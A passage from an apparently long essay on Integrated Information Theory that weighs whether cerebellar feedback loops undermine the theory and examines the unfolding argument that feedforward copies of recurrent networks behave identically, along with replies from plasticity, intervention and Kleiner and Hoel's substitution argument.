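The main route through the cerebellum is one-way, but the full circuit also contains feedback. Schmitt and colleagues describe several cell types that send signals back, and other loops run through the deep nuclei, the inferior olive and the cerebral cortex.

| Loop | Route | What it could join together |
|---|---|---|
| Golgi cells | Granule cells excite Golgi cells, which inhibit granule cells | Patches of the granule layer, including distant ones |
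| Lugaro cells | Purkinje cells inhibit Lugaro cells, which inhibit Golgi cells and so affect the granule cells that drive Purkinje cells | Purkinje cells and the granule layer |
| Nuclear feedback | Some neurons in the deep nuclei send axons back to the cerebellar cortex | A strip of cortex and its target nucleus |
| Olive | The deep nuclei inhibit cells in the olive, whose climbing fibres excite Purkinje cells, which inhibit the nuclei | Different strips, if electrical contacts link their cells in the olive |
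| Cerebral cortex | The cortex sends signals through the pons to the cerebellum, which replies through the thalamus | The cerebellum and the cortex |

The electrical contacts in the olive are small channels that let current flow directly from one cell to the next, usually in both directions, so two cells joined this way form a loop on their own.

Many of these connections are inhibitory, but that doesn't help IIT's defenders. φ depends on whether one unit's state affects another's, and a signal that stops a cell from firing does affect it. φ can also rise above zero when most of the connections point the same way, so IIT's defenders need to show more than that the cerebellum is "primarily" feedforward.

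Golgi cells also complicate the modular picture. Tononi, quoted in *The Problem with Phi*, says that the cerebellum "lacks lateral connections among its basic modules". But parallel fibres run sideways for several millimetres and cross many strips. Their connections to Purkinje cells are one-way and wouldn't integrate the strips by themselves. However, the fibres also excite distant Golgi cells, which inhibit nearby granule cells, whose own parallel fibres run back the other way. Two patches some distance apart can therefore affect each other, and a series of such links could join patches that are much further apart.

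To model the loops between the cerebellum and the cerebral cortex, Tononi simulated a well-integrated group of eight units, representing the cortex and thalamus, and attached three short chains of units that left the group and returned to it. The chains raised the group's Φ only from 61 to 63 bits. The group and chains together had a Φ of 10 bits, because each chain could add no more than the small amount of information that travelled along it. On this model, the cerebellum and cortex can influence each other without the cerebellum joining the complex that makes up a person's consciousness.

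Tononi thinks learned skills work this way. When people first attempt a task, they are conscious of every detail, and with practice, loops outside the main complex take over parts of it. But the result depends on the chains being narrow and separate. If signals crossed between the chains inside the cerebellum, as the Golgi loops might allow, the model would need to include those connections.

### How much has to pass between modules

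The best reply to the objection about loops is that a φ above zero means very little unless the cerebellum as a whole has a higher φ than its modules.

Suppose cutting the links between two modules lowers the probability of the system's next state from 0.55 to 0.50. By the formula in IIT 4.0, the loss is 0.55 × log₂(0.55 / 0.50), or about 0.08 ibits. If this is the weakest cut, the two modules together have a φ of at most 0.08 ibits, while a single loop of two units can have a φ of 2 ibits. The modules would therefore remain separate complexes despite the links between them, so finding a loop in the cerebellum isn't enough to refute IIT's account of it.

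But the balance may change as a network grows. Imagine a square sheet of modules, ten by ten, in which each border between neighbours carries 5 bits, the same as Tononi's whole network of three modules. A cut down the middle crosses ten borders, so if these amounts simply add up, it loses 50 bits, more than the 20 bits within any one module. By the 2004 measure, the whole sheet would then be the complex, even though each module's links to its neighbours were as weak as before. Balduzzi and Tononi found that φ similarly increased with the length of a side in square sheets of logic gates.

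The example is artificial, and neighbouring modules in a real cerebellum might exchange almost no information. But it shows that weak links between neighbours don't guarantee low integration in a very large sheet. We would also need to know how many modules there are, how integrated each one is, and how much information passes between them.

Computing φ for the cerebellum itself is infeasible, even setting aside the doubt about whether φ is well defined for real brains. Albantakis notes that a typical model in the IIT literature has three to six units. Even 20 on/off units, far fewer than the neurons in a cubic millimetre of cerebellum, have about a million states and a million possible subsystems, and the full set can be split in two in 524,287 ways.

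Albantakis defends small models by arguing that physicists and ecologists also learn general principles from them. This seems right for the bottleneck principle, which applies to networks of any size, but it doesn't show that the cerebellum has a bottleneck. Physicists can usually check a simple model against measurements of the real system. Here, the relevant measurement would be how strongly cerebellar patches affect one another.

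### What the modules might experience

If the defenders are right about the wiring, the cerebellum as a whole has no experience, but strong IIT still implies that each small complex inside it has one. A million complexes would have a million separate experiences, which wouldn't combine into a larger one.

*Only what exists can cause* (2022) similarly describes the spinal cord as neuronal "dust" made of many small complexes with no large one among them. On this view, even a rock is an aggregate of tiny entities that exist for themselves, so the cerebellum is hardly a special case. An experience belonging to two or three units would have almost no content and would be nothing like pain or seeing a colour.

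Whether "dust" is the right word depends on how big the modules are. Tononi's simulated modules had more than a quarter of the highest Φ he found in an eight-unit network, and a real strip of cerebellum has far more than eight cells. The 2014 paper allowed for complexes that are outside a person's main complex but have substantial Φ of their own, and called them "paraconscious". If a cerebellar strip were one of these, it would contain a subject whose experiences the person could never notice or describe. Defenders of IIT expect the strips to be much too simple for that, but this is again an estimate from anatomy. People who accept only weak IIT needn't believe in any of these subjects.

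### Newer maps and measurements

Recent maps of the brain's connections give the low-integration claim some support, but they don't test it directly.

Schmitt and colleagues combined more than 7,800 nerve-tracing studies in rats into a network of 862 regions and over 21,000 connections, including areas outside the cerebellum that exchange signals with it. They conclude that the cerebellum has both local modules and long-range integration. "Integration" here refers to how easily one region can be reached from another along the connections, which doesn't settle how much φ the network has. They also removed every region that lacked either an input or an output, which helps explain why the remaining regions are well connected. Even then, a network in which each region has an input and an output can consist of two groups of loops joined by a one-way link, and the φ of that whole network is zero.

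One of their results is more favourable to IIT. When they deleted the most significant connections, local clustering broke down quickly and irregularly, while randomly rewired versions of the network held up better. They take this as a sign that the cerebellum's integration depends on bottlenecks. A network that relies on a few critical links is likely to have a weak cut, although they didn't search for the cut that IIT requires.

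*Network analysis of the human structural connectome including the brainstem* reports that the cerebellum connects mainly to the brainstem and to very few other structures. The cerebellum initially appeared to be one of the most central parts of the network, but only because of its large volume. The researchers call their results consistent with the cerebellum taking no part in conscious processing. This evidence is fairly weak, because the cerebellum and cortex communicate through relays in the brainstem and thalamus, so we would expect a lack of direct connections whether or not the loops between them are strong. A map of connections between large structures also leaves out the loops inside the cerebellum.

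Taguchi, Kitazono and colleagues (2025), in *Association of Bidirectional Network Cores in the Brain with Perceptual Awareness*, came closer to measuring integrated information. They used brain scans of 352 people, at rest and during seven tasks, to estimate how well activity in each region predicted later activity in every other. For each way of dividing a network in two, they added up the influence in each direction and kept the smaller total, so a division with influence in only one direction scored zero. They then looked for "cores", sets of regions that have no weak division. The strongest cores lay mostly in the cerebral cortex rather than in the structures beneath it. We would expect this from IIT, but the analysis covered 200 cortical and 32 subcortical regions and left out the cerebellum.

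Researchers could extend the method to the cerebellum, but the result would be hard to interpret. Brain scans of the cerebellum mostly pick up incoming signals, so two patches might appear to influence each other because the cortex drives both. The same problem affects *The complexity of the stream of consciousness*, which notes that its finding of consciousness-related variation in the cerebellum may be controversial in light of IIT. Activity that varies with a person's level of consciousness doesn't show how strongly the parts of the cerebellum act on one another.

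Stimulation is a better test because the experimenter knows where the change began. Ellia and colleagues describe the perturbational complexity index, which researchers use for the cerebral cortex. It is high when a disturbance produces a response that is both widespread and varied. A comparable test of the cerebellum would stimulate one patch in several ways and record whether distant patches responded differently each time. The separate patches of activity that Tononi cited fit his account, but a response to one kind of input can't rule out interactions under other conditions.

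### What would make the cerebellum a counterexample

IIT's account would be hard to defend if researchers found a large set of cerebellar neurons, spread over many strips, with a higher φ than any strip alone and a Φ comparable to the cortex's. A new loop between a few cells wouldn't be enough, nor would a φ slightly above zero for the whole cerebellum. Researchers would have to show that changing activity in one region reliably changes activity in distant regions, that the influence is just as strong in the other direction, and that the parts influence each other this way however the set is divided. They would also have to hold activity in the rest of the brain steady, to be sure that the effects travelled within the cerebellum.

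Such a finding would rule out the explanation that Tononi and his colleagues have given since 2004, but it wouldn't strictly refute IIT. If the set were separate from the person's own complex, IIT would imply that everyone with a healthy cerebellum has a second rich consciousness in their skull. Patients' reports couldn't contradict this, and a determined defender could accept it, but that would be hard for defenders who cite the unconscious cerebellum as evidence for the theory.

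If the cerebellum and cortex together had a higher φ than the cortex alone, IIT would imply that losing the cerebellum directly removes something from a person's experience. The most damaging result for the theory would be if this were the case, but adults who had suddenly lost their cerebellum could describe their experience in detail and it was the same as before. IIT would then be wrong about a system that can report its experience.

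## A feedforward copy of a recurrent network

When a woman without a cerebellum tells her doctor that she feels sick, we take her words as evidence that she is conscious. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) claim in *The Unfolding Argument* that evidence of this kind can never support a causal structure theory such as IIT. They rely on unfolding, which means replacing a recurrent network with a feedforward one that has the same input-output behaviour. According to IIT, the original may be conscious but the copy can't be. Yet the copy would press the same buttons and describe the same experiences, so its behaviour couldn't show that it lacked consciousness.

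IIT's defenders already knew that such copies exist. Oizumi and colleagues built a small one in 2014 and concluded that behaviour is not always a reliable guide to consciousness. Doerig and colleagues conclude from the existence of these copies that the theory is at fault.

### The premises and the dilemma

In one common experiment on consciousness, researchers flash an arrow on a screen and then show a second arrow. If the second follows soon enough, people don't see the first. In another, researchers show a cat to one eye and a house to the other, and people see only one picture at a time, which changes every few seconds. Researchers know this because people tell them what they saw or press a button. Doerig and colleagues therefore treat every experiment as an input-output function, in which stimuli go in and reports come out. Stimulating the brain with electrodes or magnetic pulses counts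 as further input.

The argument has four premises:

1. Scientists who study consciousness rely on physical measurements, which they base on subjects' reports.
2. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward system with the same input-output behaviour, and the reverse is also true.
3. No experiment can distinguish two systems with the same input-output behaviour, unless it measures their internal workings.
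4. Scientists can't assume in advance that a measure of brain activity indicates consciousness, because the brain basis of consciousness is what they are trying to discover.

Doerig and colleagues conclude that causal structure theories are either false or outside science. The theories are false if the feedforward copy can be conscious, because they hold that consciousness requires loops. Defenders who insist that the copy is unconscious put their theory outside science, because the copy and the original give the same results in every experiment that could settle the question.

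Suppose we build two small robots that behave identically, one with loops and one without. An engineer could open them up and see which has loops, but that would show which robot is conscious only if we already believed that consciousness requires loops, which is the claim we wanted to test. Supporters of different theories might disagree about the same robot, and so might supporters of different versions of IIT, since feedforward systems scored above zero in versions before 2014. *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* (2020) similarly argues that nobody can test a theory's predictions directly, because the process it holds responsible for consciousness need not accompany any particular behaviour.

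Doerig and colleagues overstate IIT when they describe it as implying that recurrent systems are always conscious, because a network with a loop in one part can still have a φ of zero as a whole. But their argument only requires that some recurrent networks be conscious according to IIT, and many are.

The argument is aimed much more at strong IIT than at weak IIT. Doerig and colleagues accept that φ may be a good marker of consciousness in people. Brains must fit inside a skull and use little energy, and recurrent networks usually need fewer neurons than feedforward ones to do the same job. A waking brain may therefore have a high φ because it is processing a lot of information efficiently, and φ would then rise and fall with consciousness without being identical to it. On this view, hospitals could use φ to measure consciousness well even if strong IIT were false.

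### An implant and a feedforward brain

Doerig and colleagues illustrate the dilemma by imagining that a surgeon replaces the parts of someone's brain that process sound with a feedforward implant. The implant receives and sends the same nerve signals as the original tissue, so the rest of the brain works as before. The patient still understands speech and says that they enjoy the sound of rain. If a causal structure theory implies that their experience of sound has changed, nothing the patient reports could confirm the change.

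IIT doesn't necessarily imply that the patient with the implant hears nothing. The sound areas of a real brain receive signals from other areas as well as from the ears. If the implant does too, its units lie on loops that run through the rest of the brain, even though it has no loops inside. Some of its units might then belong to the patient's complex. IIT would still imply that the experience differs, because the causes and effects within the complex would be different.

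A completely feedforward brain avoids this complication. It would describe seeing red exactly as a person does, fall for the same visual illusions, and show the same outward signs of sleep and waking. According to IIT, it would never have any experience. Doerig and colleagues admit that probably nobody will ever build such a brain, but think the argument doesn't depend on building one, since we could apply the same reasoning to the smallest piece of brain relevant to consciousness under a given theory.

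They also point to existing AI systems. In 2013, researchers trained a feedforward network to play Atari video games at a superhuman level, and in 2015 others did the same with a recurrent network. These results show that both kinds of network can perform a difficult task, but two players with similar scores may make quite different moves. The argument depends on copies that behave identically, and showing that such copies exist requires mathematics.

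### One layer for each time step

The simplest way to unfold a network is to build a new copy of all its units for every moment of its activity. In the two-unit loop from earlier, A and B each take on the other's previous state. We need four layers of two units each to copy the loop's starting state and the three steps that follow. We set the first layer to the starting state. In each later layer, A copies the previous layer's B, and B copies the previous layer's A. After one step, the second layer is in the state that the loop would be in at that time. The same is true of the third layer after two steps and the fourth layer after three.

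Signals in the copy move only to the next layer, so the copy is feedforward and its φ is zero, whereas the loop's φ was 2 ibits.

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works for any network of on/off units that update together, provided each unit's next state depends only on the network's present state. The units may be noisy, in which case the copy matches the probability of every outcome. To copy a network of n units that runs for T steps, the feedforward network needs n(T + 1) units, with one layer for the starting state and one for each step.

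| Network | Steps | Units in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Loop of 2 units | 3 | 8 |
| 4 units | 2 | 12 |
| 10 units | 100 | 1,010 |
| 86 billion neurons, one second | 1,000 | about 86 trillion |
| 86 billion neurons, 80 years | 2.5 trillion | about 2 × 10²³ |

The figures for the brain treat each neuron as a single on/off unit and each step as a millisecond, roughly the length of a nerve impulse. They are probably far too low, because a real neuron's response also depends on its chemistry and on signals that arrived some time ago, and the copy would need extra units to represent these.

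A layered copy also works for only a limited number of time steps. A recurrent network can keep a record of a button press indefinitely by passing a signal around a loop. In the copy, the signal moves forward one layer per step and is lost after the last layer. Tononi and Koch accept that feedforward networks can reproduce the behaviour of recurrent ones for computations with a maximum number of time steps. A copy that works for longer than the experiment lasts is enough for the unfolding argument.

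If new signals arrive from outside during the run, every layer needs its own external connection, and the answer appears in a different layer each time. The copy that Oizumi and colleagues built in 2014 instead passes the recent states of its units along chains, with one link for each step it has to store, so that later units can combine old signals with new ones. The original recurrent network had a Φ of 0.76 (as IIT 3.0 defined it) in the state they examined. The copy matched its behaviour for at least four steps, over 6,561 (9⁴) possible inputs. It had many more units and connections, and its early layers had to run faster than the original to make up for the extra stages.

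Doerig and colleagues rely on a different theorem. In 1989, Kurt Hornik and two colleagues proved that feedforward networks are "universal approximators", which means that a large enough one can approximate any input-output function as closely as we like. Recurrent networks have the same property. The theorem guarantees that a suitable feedforward network exists, but doesn't provide a way to find it or specify how large it must be. In practice, one would train a feedforward network on examples of the recurrent network's behaviour until their outputs matched closely enough.

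Unlike such a trained network, a layered copy matches the original exactly for as long as it runs, so nobody can object that a small discrepancy might distinguish the two. It also goes through every internal state of the original in the same order, although each state occurs in a new set of units, whereas a trained network might reach the same answers through entirely different steps. Someone who thinks that consciousness depends on a system's steps, and not just on its answers, could therefore reasonably accept the layered copy as conscious and reject the trained network.

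### Two small networks with the same behaviour

He and his colleagues also give an example that one can check by hand, in which the copy is no larger than the original. The recurrent network has four noisy XOR gates. An XOR gate is a logic unit that switches on when an odd number of its inputs are on. Each gate takes the other three as inputs, and the four produce the correct result with probabilities of 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. The network's input is the starting state of gate 1, and its output is the state of gate 1 two steps later.

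The calculation is easier if we write "off" as +1 and "on" as −1, because an XOR gate then simply multiplies its inputs. Let s₁ to s₄ be the starting states. We can represent noise as another factor, n, which is +1 when a gate is right and −1 when it is wrong. After one step, unit 2 is in the state n₂s₁s₃s₄, unit 3 is in n₃s₁s₂s₄, and unit 4 is in n₄s₁s₂s₃. At the second step, unit 1 multiplies these three together and adds a noise factor of its own:

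output = n₁ × (n₂s₁s₃s₄) × (n₃s₁s₂s₄) × (n₄s₁s₂s₃).

The states s₂, s₃ and s₄ each appear twice and cancel out, because (−1) × (−1) = 1. The input s₁ appears three times, so one copy remains. The output is therefore n₁n₂n₃n₄s₁, the input multiplied by four noise factors.

A gate that is right with probability 0.78 has a noise factor that averages 0.78 − 0.22 = 0.56. The other three average 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70. The errors are independent, so we can multiply the averages:

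0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 = 0.155.

An average of 0.155 means that the output equals the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or about 0.578, whatever states the other three units started in.

The feedforward network is a chain of four units. The first unit's state is a coin flip unless someone sets it, and each later unit copies the one before it with a reliability of about 0.697. The input is again the starting state of unit 1, and the output is the state of unit 3 two steps later. The signal passes through two noisy copies, with noise factors that average 0.394 each, and 0.394 × 0.394 is also 0.155. So from any given starting state, the two networks produce each output with exactly the same probability.

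Their integrated information differs. The probability that all four gates in the recurrent network produce the correct output is 0.78 × 0.80 × 0.83 × 0.85 = 0.440. The weakest cut severs the three connections into the least reliable gate. That gate is then correct with probability 0.5, which lowers the joint probability to 0.282. By the formula in IIT 4.0, φ is 0.440 × log₂(0.440 / 0.282), or 0.28 ibits. The chain is feedforward, so its φ is zero.

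If a researcher can only set the input and read the output two steps later, no number of trials will distinguish the networks, but recording a single unit inside them will. One step after the start, unit 2 of the chain holds a copy of the input, possibly with an error, while unit 2 of the recurrent network has responded to units 1, 3 and 4 together. If units 3 and 4 started in different states, recordings of unit 2 will tend to give opposite results in the two networks. He and colleagues calculate that with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time, a researcher would reach odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials by recording this unit, or in about four by recording all four units.

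These two networks match only at a delay of two steps. If the researcher reads the corresponding units after one step, the probability of a given output can differ by 48 percentage points, and after three steps it can differ by 7. The shared behaviour is also extremely simple, since the output agrees with the input only slightly more often than a coin flip would. But these limits are specific to this pair. A 12-unit layered copy of the recurrent network would match all four gates at both steps.

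He and colleagues conclude that the unfolding argument shows only that we can't tell implementations apart by behaviour alone. They are right, so whether a brain has a high φ is partly an experimental question. But Doerig and colleagues already made an exception for measurements of a system's internal workings. They object that such measurements don't reveal which system is conscious. After 17 trials, the researcher knows which network has the loops but has learned nothing about whether loops matter for experience.

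### Copies that need no extra units

Oizumi and colleagues suggested that evolution would favour integrated networks, partly because they save units and wiring. This might explain why conscious creatures evolved even if unconscious ones could have behaved the same way. Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, show that integration doesn't always save units and wiring.

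One of Hanson and Walker's examples has two gates, each of which reads the states of both. The first is on if both were on at the previous step (AND), and the second is on if at least one was (OR). If both gates are off or both are on, they stay that way. If only the first is on, then at the next step only the second is on, and the pair stays in that state. The system has positive Φ under the version of the theory they used.

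The same four situations can be described with two new units. The first is on whenever the old gates disagree. Whether the old gates agree never changes, so this unit only has to repeat its own previous state. The second can then be an OR gate that takes its inputs from the first unit and itself. The new system goes through the same sequence of situations with the same number of units, but no signal passes from the second unit back to the first, so Φ for the pair is zero. Hanson and Walker do the same with a system of three gates.

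Hanson and Walker's copies are weaker than layered ones in some respects. The units may read their own previous states, so the copies aren't strictly feedforward, and according to IIT 4.0 a unit that acts on itself could be a tiny complex. The examples have no input except the passage of time. The match also depends on translating between two codes, so someone who watched a single unit in each system would see different sequences. Hanson and Walker say the method works only for computations with enough symmetry, and that some computations with eight states can't run on three units without feedback. Efficiency may therefore explain why brains have loops, but loops don't always make a system more efficient.

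### Adding integrated information without changing behaviour

Unfolding lowers φ to zero without changing behaviour. Doerig and colleagues also describe how to raise φ as high as we like. They start with any feedforward network and send the signals from one of its middle layers into a device with a very high φ, such as one of the large grids of logic gates that IIT counts as highly conscious. The device scrambles the signals. An added feedforward network then unscrambles them and passes them to the next layer of the original network, so the original network's output stays the same.

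If the original network computes F and the device performs the operation g, the extra stages compute g and then its inverse, g⁻¹, so the whole network still computes F. This works only if g never turns two different signals into the same one, because they could not then be separated. Earlier signals must also not affect the device's later outputs, or the unscrambling network would have to remove those effects too. Doerig and colleagues mention a suitable operation, multiplication by a type of matrix that always has an inverse. Since the feedforward parts contribute no φ, the system's φ is that of the device.

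They also describe a second method, in which the device helps compute the output. In an echo state network, input signals drive activity in a fixed recurrent network, called a reservoir, and a feedforward network learns to produce the correct output from that activity. If the reservoir is large and varied enough, this can approximate any function. A system with a high-φ device as its reservoir could therefore have almost any behaviour and an enormous φ.

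Doerig and colleagues call the combination of unfolding and these constructions a double dissociation between causal structure and experimental results. A system could behave as if awake with a φ of zero, or as if asleep with a very high φ.

The same trick applies to what a system experiences. According to IIT, some structure of causes and effects is identical to the experience of smelling ham. Suppose we build a recurrent network with that structure, insert it into a feedforward network used in the cat and house experiment, and undo the recurrent network's effect on the signals. The system will report that it sees a cat even though, according to IIT, it is smelling ham.

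This example is less damaging to IIT than it first seems. The inserted network is the only complex in the system, and the parts that produce the report lie outside it. IIT doesn't imply that a machine's output describes the experience of any complex it contains, just as it doesn't imply that people can describe the minute experiences that may exist in their cerebellum. The example does show that if IIT is true, a report can be completely wrong about the only experience in the system that produced it. Anyone who uses reports to test IIT must therefore assume that human brains aren't built this way.

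### Whether functionalist theories escape

Doerig and colleagues think their argument favours functionalism, because unfolding a network changes its wiring but not its function. If consciousness depends on the function, the copy is conscious too, and its reports are true. They apply this reasoning to global workspace theory, to predictive processing, and to higher-order theories, on which a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in it.

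Global workspace theorists usually describe the workspace as a highly recurrent network in the front and upper parts of the brain. Doerig and colleagues sketch a feedforward version. Two networks process information from two senses, such as sight and hearing, and send their results to a workspace. The workspace is a series of layers, each copying the one before, so the information stays available and other processes can read it from any layer. This system creates contents and makes them widely available, which Doerig and colleagues take to be the functions that matter. They say that if a global workspace theorist held that recurrence itself is essential, the theory would become a causal structure theory and the argument would apply to it too.

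Albantakis, who helped to develop IIT, replies that it is a matter of interpretation whether global workspace theory requires a particular causal structure. A giant table that lists the right output for every possible input would behave exactly like a person, but it is hard to say where in the table anything gets broadcast. Albantakis asks what behaviour could show that such a table contains a global workspace, and notes that nobody has a principled way to decide.

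This is a serious problem for the claim that functionalists escape the argument. Like loops, broadcasting happens inside a system, and behaviour doesn't reveal it. If global workspace theorists say that the table is unconscious, they must explain how we could know, given that it passes every test. If they say that it is conscious, they give up the idea that broadcasting is necessary. The layered copy avoids this difficulty because it preserves the original's internal steps, but the second premise requires only the same input-output behaviour, which the table has. As Albantakis recounts, *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) generalised the argument beyond loops to any mechanism that could be replaced without changing a system's outward responses. Only functionalists who think that input-output behaviour is all that matters clearly avoid the problem, and few hold that view.

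Albantakis points out that some researchers consider recurrent processing theory compatible with functionalism, if "recurrent" describes a step in an algorithm instead of physical wiring. If the theory requires only that a system revise its early results in light of later ones, a feedforward copy meets that requirement too, so the copy doesn't count against the theory. IIT can't be interpreted this way, because its defenders hold that consciousness depends on physical causes and effects.

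### Comparison with philosophical zombies

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experience. If it touches a hot stove, it shouts and pulls its hand away, but feels no pain. Some philosophers argue that if zombies are possible, no description of how a brain works, however complete, can explain why it is conscious.

A feedforward brain sounds much like a zombie, and Oizumi and colleagues used that word for their own feedforward copy. But Doerig and colleagues say that the zombie argument is directed at every physical account of consciousness, including functionalist ones, while theirs is directed only at causal structure theories. One can also answer the zombie argument by denying that zombies are possible, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett does, but one can't deny that unfolded networks are possible, because there is a method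 for building them.

The two arguments also begin with different assumptions. Someone who uses the zombie argument has to assume that a being could lack experience despite behaving like us. Doerig and colleagues claim that a causal structure theory has a problem whether or not a feedforward brain would be conscious, and they don't assume either answer.

Hanson and Walker take zombies as a sign that a theory allowing them is flawed. They propose that a measure of consciousness should give the same value to any two systems that go through matching sequences of states, however their parts are wired. The three tollbooth circuits showed that IIT fails this test. But the test assumes that wiring matters only through its effect on the sequence of states, which is close to what IIT's defenders deny. Hanson and Walker recognise that one could instead define consciousness by a system's particular logical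 wiring, but they think one could accept this only as an axiom because it is untestable.

Accepting an unconscious feedforward brain is a smaller concession for IIT's defenders than accepting philosophical zombies. In the best-known version of the thought experiment, a zombie is physically identical to a conscious person, so nothing physical could explain why only the person has experiences. The feedforward brain matches a person only in behaviour. It differs physically in how its parts affect one another, which is what consciousness depends on according to IIT.

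## Replies to the unfolding argument

Albantakis and colleagues, like Oizumi and colleagues before them, accept that feedforward copies of recurrent networks are possible, but do not accept that a copy's behaviour is evidence of experience. Other researchers made the boldest attempt to show that some recurrent networks have no feedforward equivalent. One of them, Aaron Schurger, had co-written the unfolding argument.

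### Networks whose connections change

Connections between neurons get stronger or weaker with use, which neuroscientists call plasticity, so the same sound may affect a brain differently the second time. In *A Caveat Regarding the Unfolding Argument* (2025), Vikas O'Reilly-Shah, Alessandro Selvitella and Schurger offer proofs that no feedforward network with fixed connections is equivalent to a recurrent network whose connections change rapidly. The proofs concern how the recurrent network depends on its history, how it responds to disturbances, and what resources a copy would need. In the version published in June 2026, they say their results don't establish that plasticity or recurrence is necessary for consciousness. They claim only that researchers can still test whether either matters, despite the unfolding argument.

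Whether this helps IIT depends on what counts as a fixed copy. Suppose a unit receives a click at some moments and silence at others. Each click strengthens its connection by one level, from 0 up to 3, and the unit fires only if a click arrives when the connection is at level 3. It therefore first fires on the fourth click. A network without memory couldn't do this, because it would have to respond differently to the first and fourth clicks, which are the same input.

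But we can treat the strength of the connection as part of the network's state and store it as a level from 0 to 3 in two on/off units. The rule for strengthening the connection then becomes a rule for updating those units, in which a click adds one to the level if it is below 3. Each unit's next state depends only on the present state and whether there is a new click, so we can still build one layer for each time step. Each layer receives the level from the previous layer and a click or silence from outside, and passes on the new level. The copy fires at the fourth click, even though its connections never change and no signal returns to a unit it has passed through.

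The copy does become larger. A network of 10 units has 100 connections if every unit connects to every unit, including itself. If eight on/off units store the strength of each connection, a layer needs 810 units instead of 10, and a copy that runs for 100 steps needs 81,810 instead of 1,010. That is wasteful, but the number of units grows only in proportion to the running time. Storing a separate answer for every possible history would take far more units, because even a single on/off input has about 10³⁰ possible histories of 100 steps.

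Objections about resources often seem to concern the second kind of copy. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* (2022) suggests that unfolding a human brain for even a few hundred milliseconds may take "supra-astronomical resources". At the earlier rough rate of 86 trillion units per second of brain activity, 300 milliseconds would take about 26 trillion units. A realistic figure would be far higher, but the unfolding argument doesn't depend on anyone building the copy. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, points out that many of the proofs about plasticity assume limited resources, so they don't rule out an enormous static system that contains every possible history.

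Like any layered copy, this one eventually runs out of layers, whereas the original can stay at level 3 forever. The same is true of a loop with fixed connections and its copy, so plasticity makes no difference here.

*Time consciousness*, a 2021 paper, questions the use of separate time steps. It describes unfolding as a comparison between systems that receive an input at one moment and give an output at another, and links this to the view, which Doerig and colleagues have defended elsewhere, that perception comes in discrete moments. If experience flows continuously, a layered copy might miss something. But with short enough steps, a copy of any well-behaved network will match the original's output as closely as we like over a limited time. IIT's defenders also can't easily use this objection, since their own formulas measure a system's causal power from one step to the next.

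Hoel has a more general argument, that a system which doesn't learn can never stand in for one that does. He considers three ways in which it might try:

- It could keep a record of the past inside itself. Its responses would then change with experience, so it would be a learning system after all.
- Someone could feed it the whole history along with each new input, as happens with a language model that rereads the entire conversation before each reply. But then it wouldn't be getting the same input as the original.
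- Someone could swap in a new static system at every moment. Hoel thinks this would only reconstruct the original as it went along, so nobody could test the series separately.

The layered copy keeps its record inside itself, so it learns by Hoel's standard. A critic of IIT needs only this example of a system that learns with no loops and a φ of zero. Hoel's argument might protect a theory that ties consciousness to learning, but not one that requires recurrence. He still counts IIT and recurrent processing theory among the theories that unfolding refutes.

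The original network and its unfolded copy respond differently to interference. If one unit of a loop is permanently silenced, it stays silent at every later step. Silencing the corresponding unit in one layer of the copy affects only one step, so it would have to be silenced in every later layer too. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) makes a similar point with a network of two units. One unit copies the other's state, and the other combines the first unit's state with an outside signal through an XOR gate. Unfolding this network preserves its inputs and outputs but not its internal mechanism. The paper concludes that the unfolding argument works against theories based only on what a system actually does, but not against those that also consider what it would do under intervention.

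In IIT, φ depends on what would happen if someone cut the system's connections. But as with the two matched networks of noisy gates, finding a difference in mechanism doesn't show which system is conscious.

### The ban on brain measurements

In 2020 Johannes Kleiner put the unfolding argument into mathematical form. He proved that if its premises are all true, almost every theory of consciousness has the problem that Doerig and colleagues had attributed to causal structure theories. He then argued that one premise is unwarranted, namely that researchers can't use measures of brain activity to test a theory of consciousness. Without that premise, the argument no longer works.

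Doerig and colleagues are right that researchers can't assume at the outset which brain activity indicates consciousness. But this only rules out brain measures that nobody has checked against reports. Researchers already record certain involuntary eye movements instead of asking people what they see, after checking that the movements match what people report. Doerig and colleagues accept measurements that reliably correlate with reports, so it is hard to see why they should treat brain activity differently once it has passed the same check.

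However, testing a brain measure in people doesn't tell us what it means in a feedforward copy. Suppose φ could be measured and matched people's reports perfectly through waking, sleep and anaesthesia. A doctor could then reasonably use it to judge whether an unresponsive patient was conscious. But in a feedforward brain, φ would be zero even while the brain reported being wide awake. The earlier results couldn't show whether to believe φ or the report, because the two had agreed in everyone tested.

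Doerig and colleagues go further and argue that correlations between reports and causal structure can't support a causal structure theory even in people, since infinitely many other systems could give the same reports with different structures. This seems too strong. We can tell a real tree's age from its rings even though a carpenter could make a fake trunk with any number of them. But we can find out a fake trunk's age in another way, such as by asking the carpenter, and we have no comparable way to find out whether a feedforward brain is conscious. Kleiner's objection therefore supports the use of φ in human brains, which matters most to weak IIT, more than it supports the universal claim of strong IIT.

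### The substitution argument

Kleiner and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel also worked out how far the problem extends beyond loops. In *Falsification and consciousness*, they divide the data from an experiment into two parts. Researchers use one part, usually a report, to infer what the subject experiences, and feed the other, such as a brain scan or a wiring diagram, into the theory to predict that experience. The theory fails the test if the predicted and inferred experiences don't match.

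Suppose a woman says she sees a cat, and the theory, applied to her brain scan, predicts that she does. We then replace her with a system that gives the same report but has different internal workings, for which the theory predicts no experience. The researcher, who has only the report as evidence, again infers that the subject sees a cat. The same inference can't match two incompatible predictions, so it must conflict with the theory's prediction in at least one case.

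A single mismatch needn't refute the theory, because the inference might be wrong instead. Kleiner and Hoel note that predictions nobody can check are not unusual in science. The problem is serious if a substitute exists for every possible report, and they prove that one does under two conditions. First, every prediction the theory makes must be incompatible with at least one other, so that the theory carries some information. Second, the data behind the predictions must be independent of the reports, so that either can change while the other stays the same. Then either every inference from a report is wrong or the theory is already false.

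Unfolding is one way to replace a system with another that works differently inside but produces the same output. We could also add hidden units to an artificial network without changing its output, or replace a brain with a general-purpose computer programmed to respond in the same way. Any theory whose predictions depend on a system's internal workings is therefore open to the same objection, including most versions of global workspace theory.

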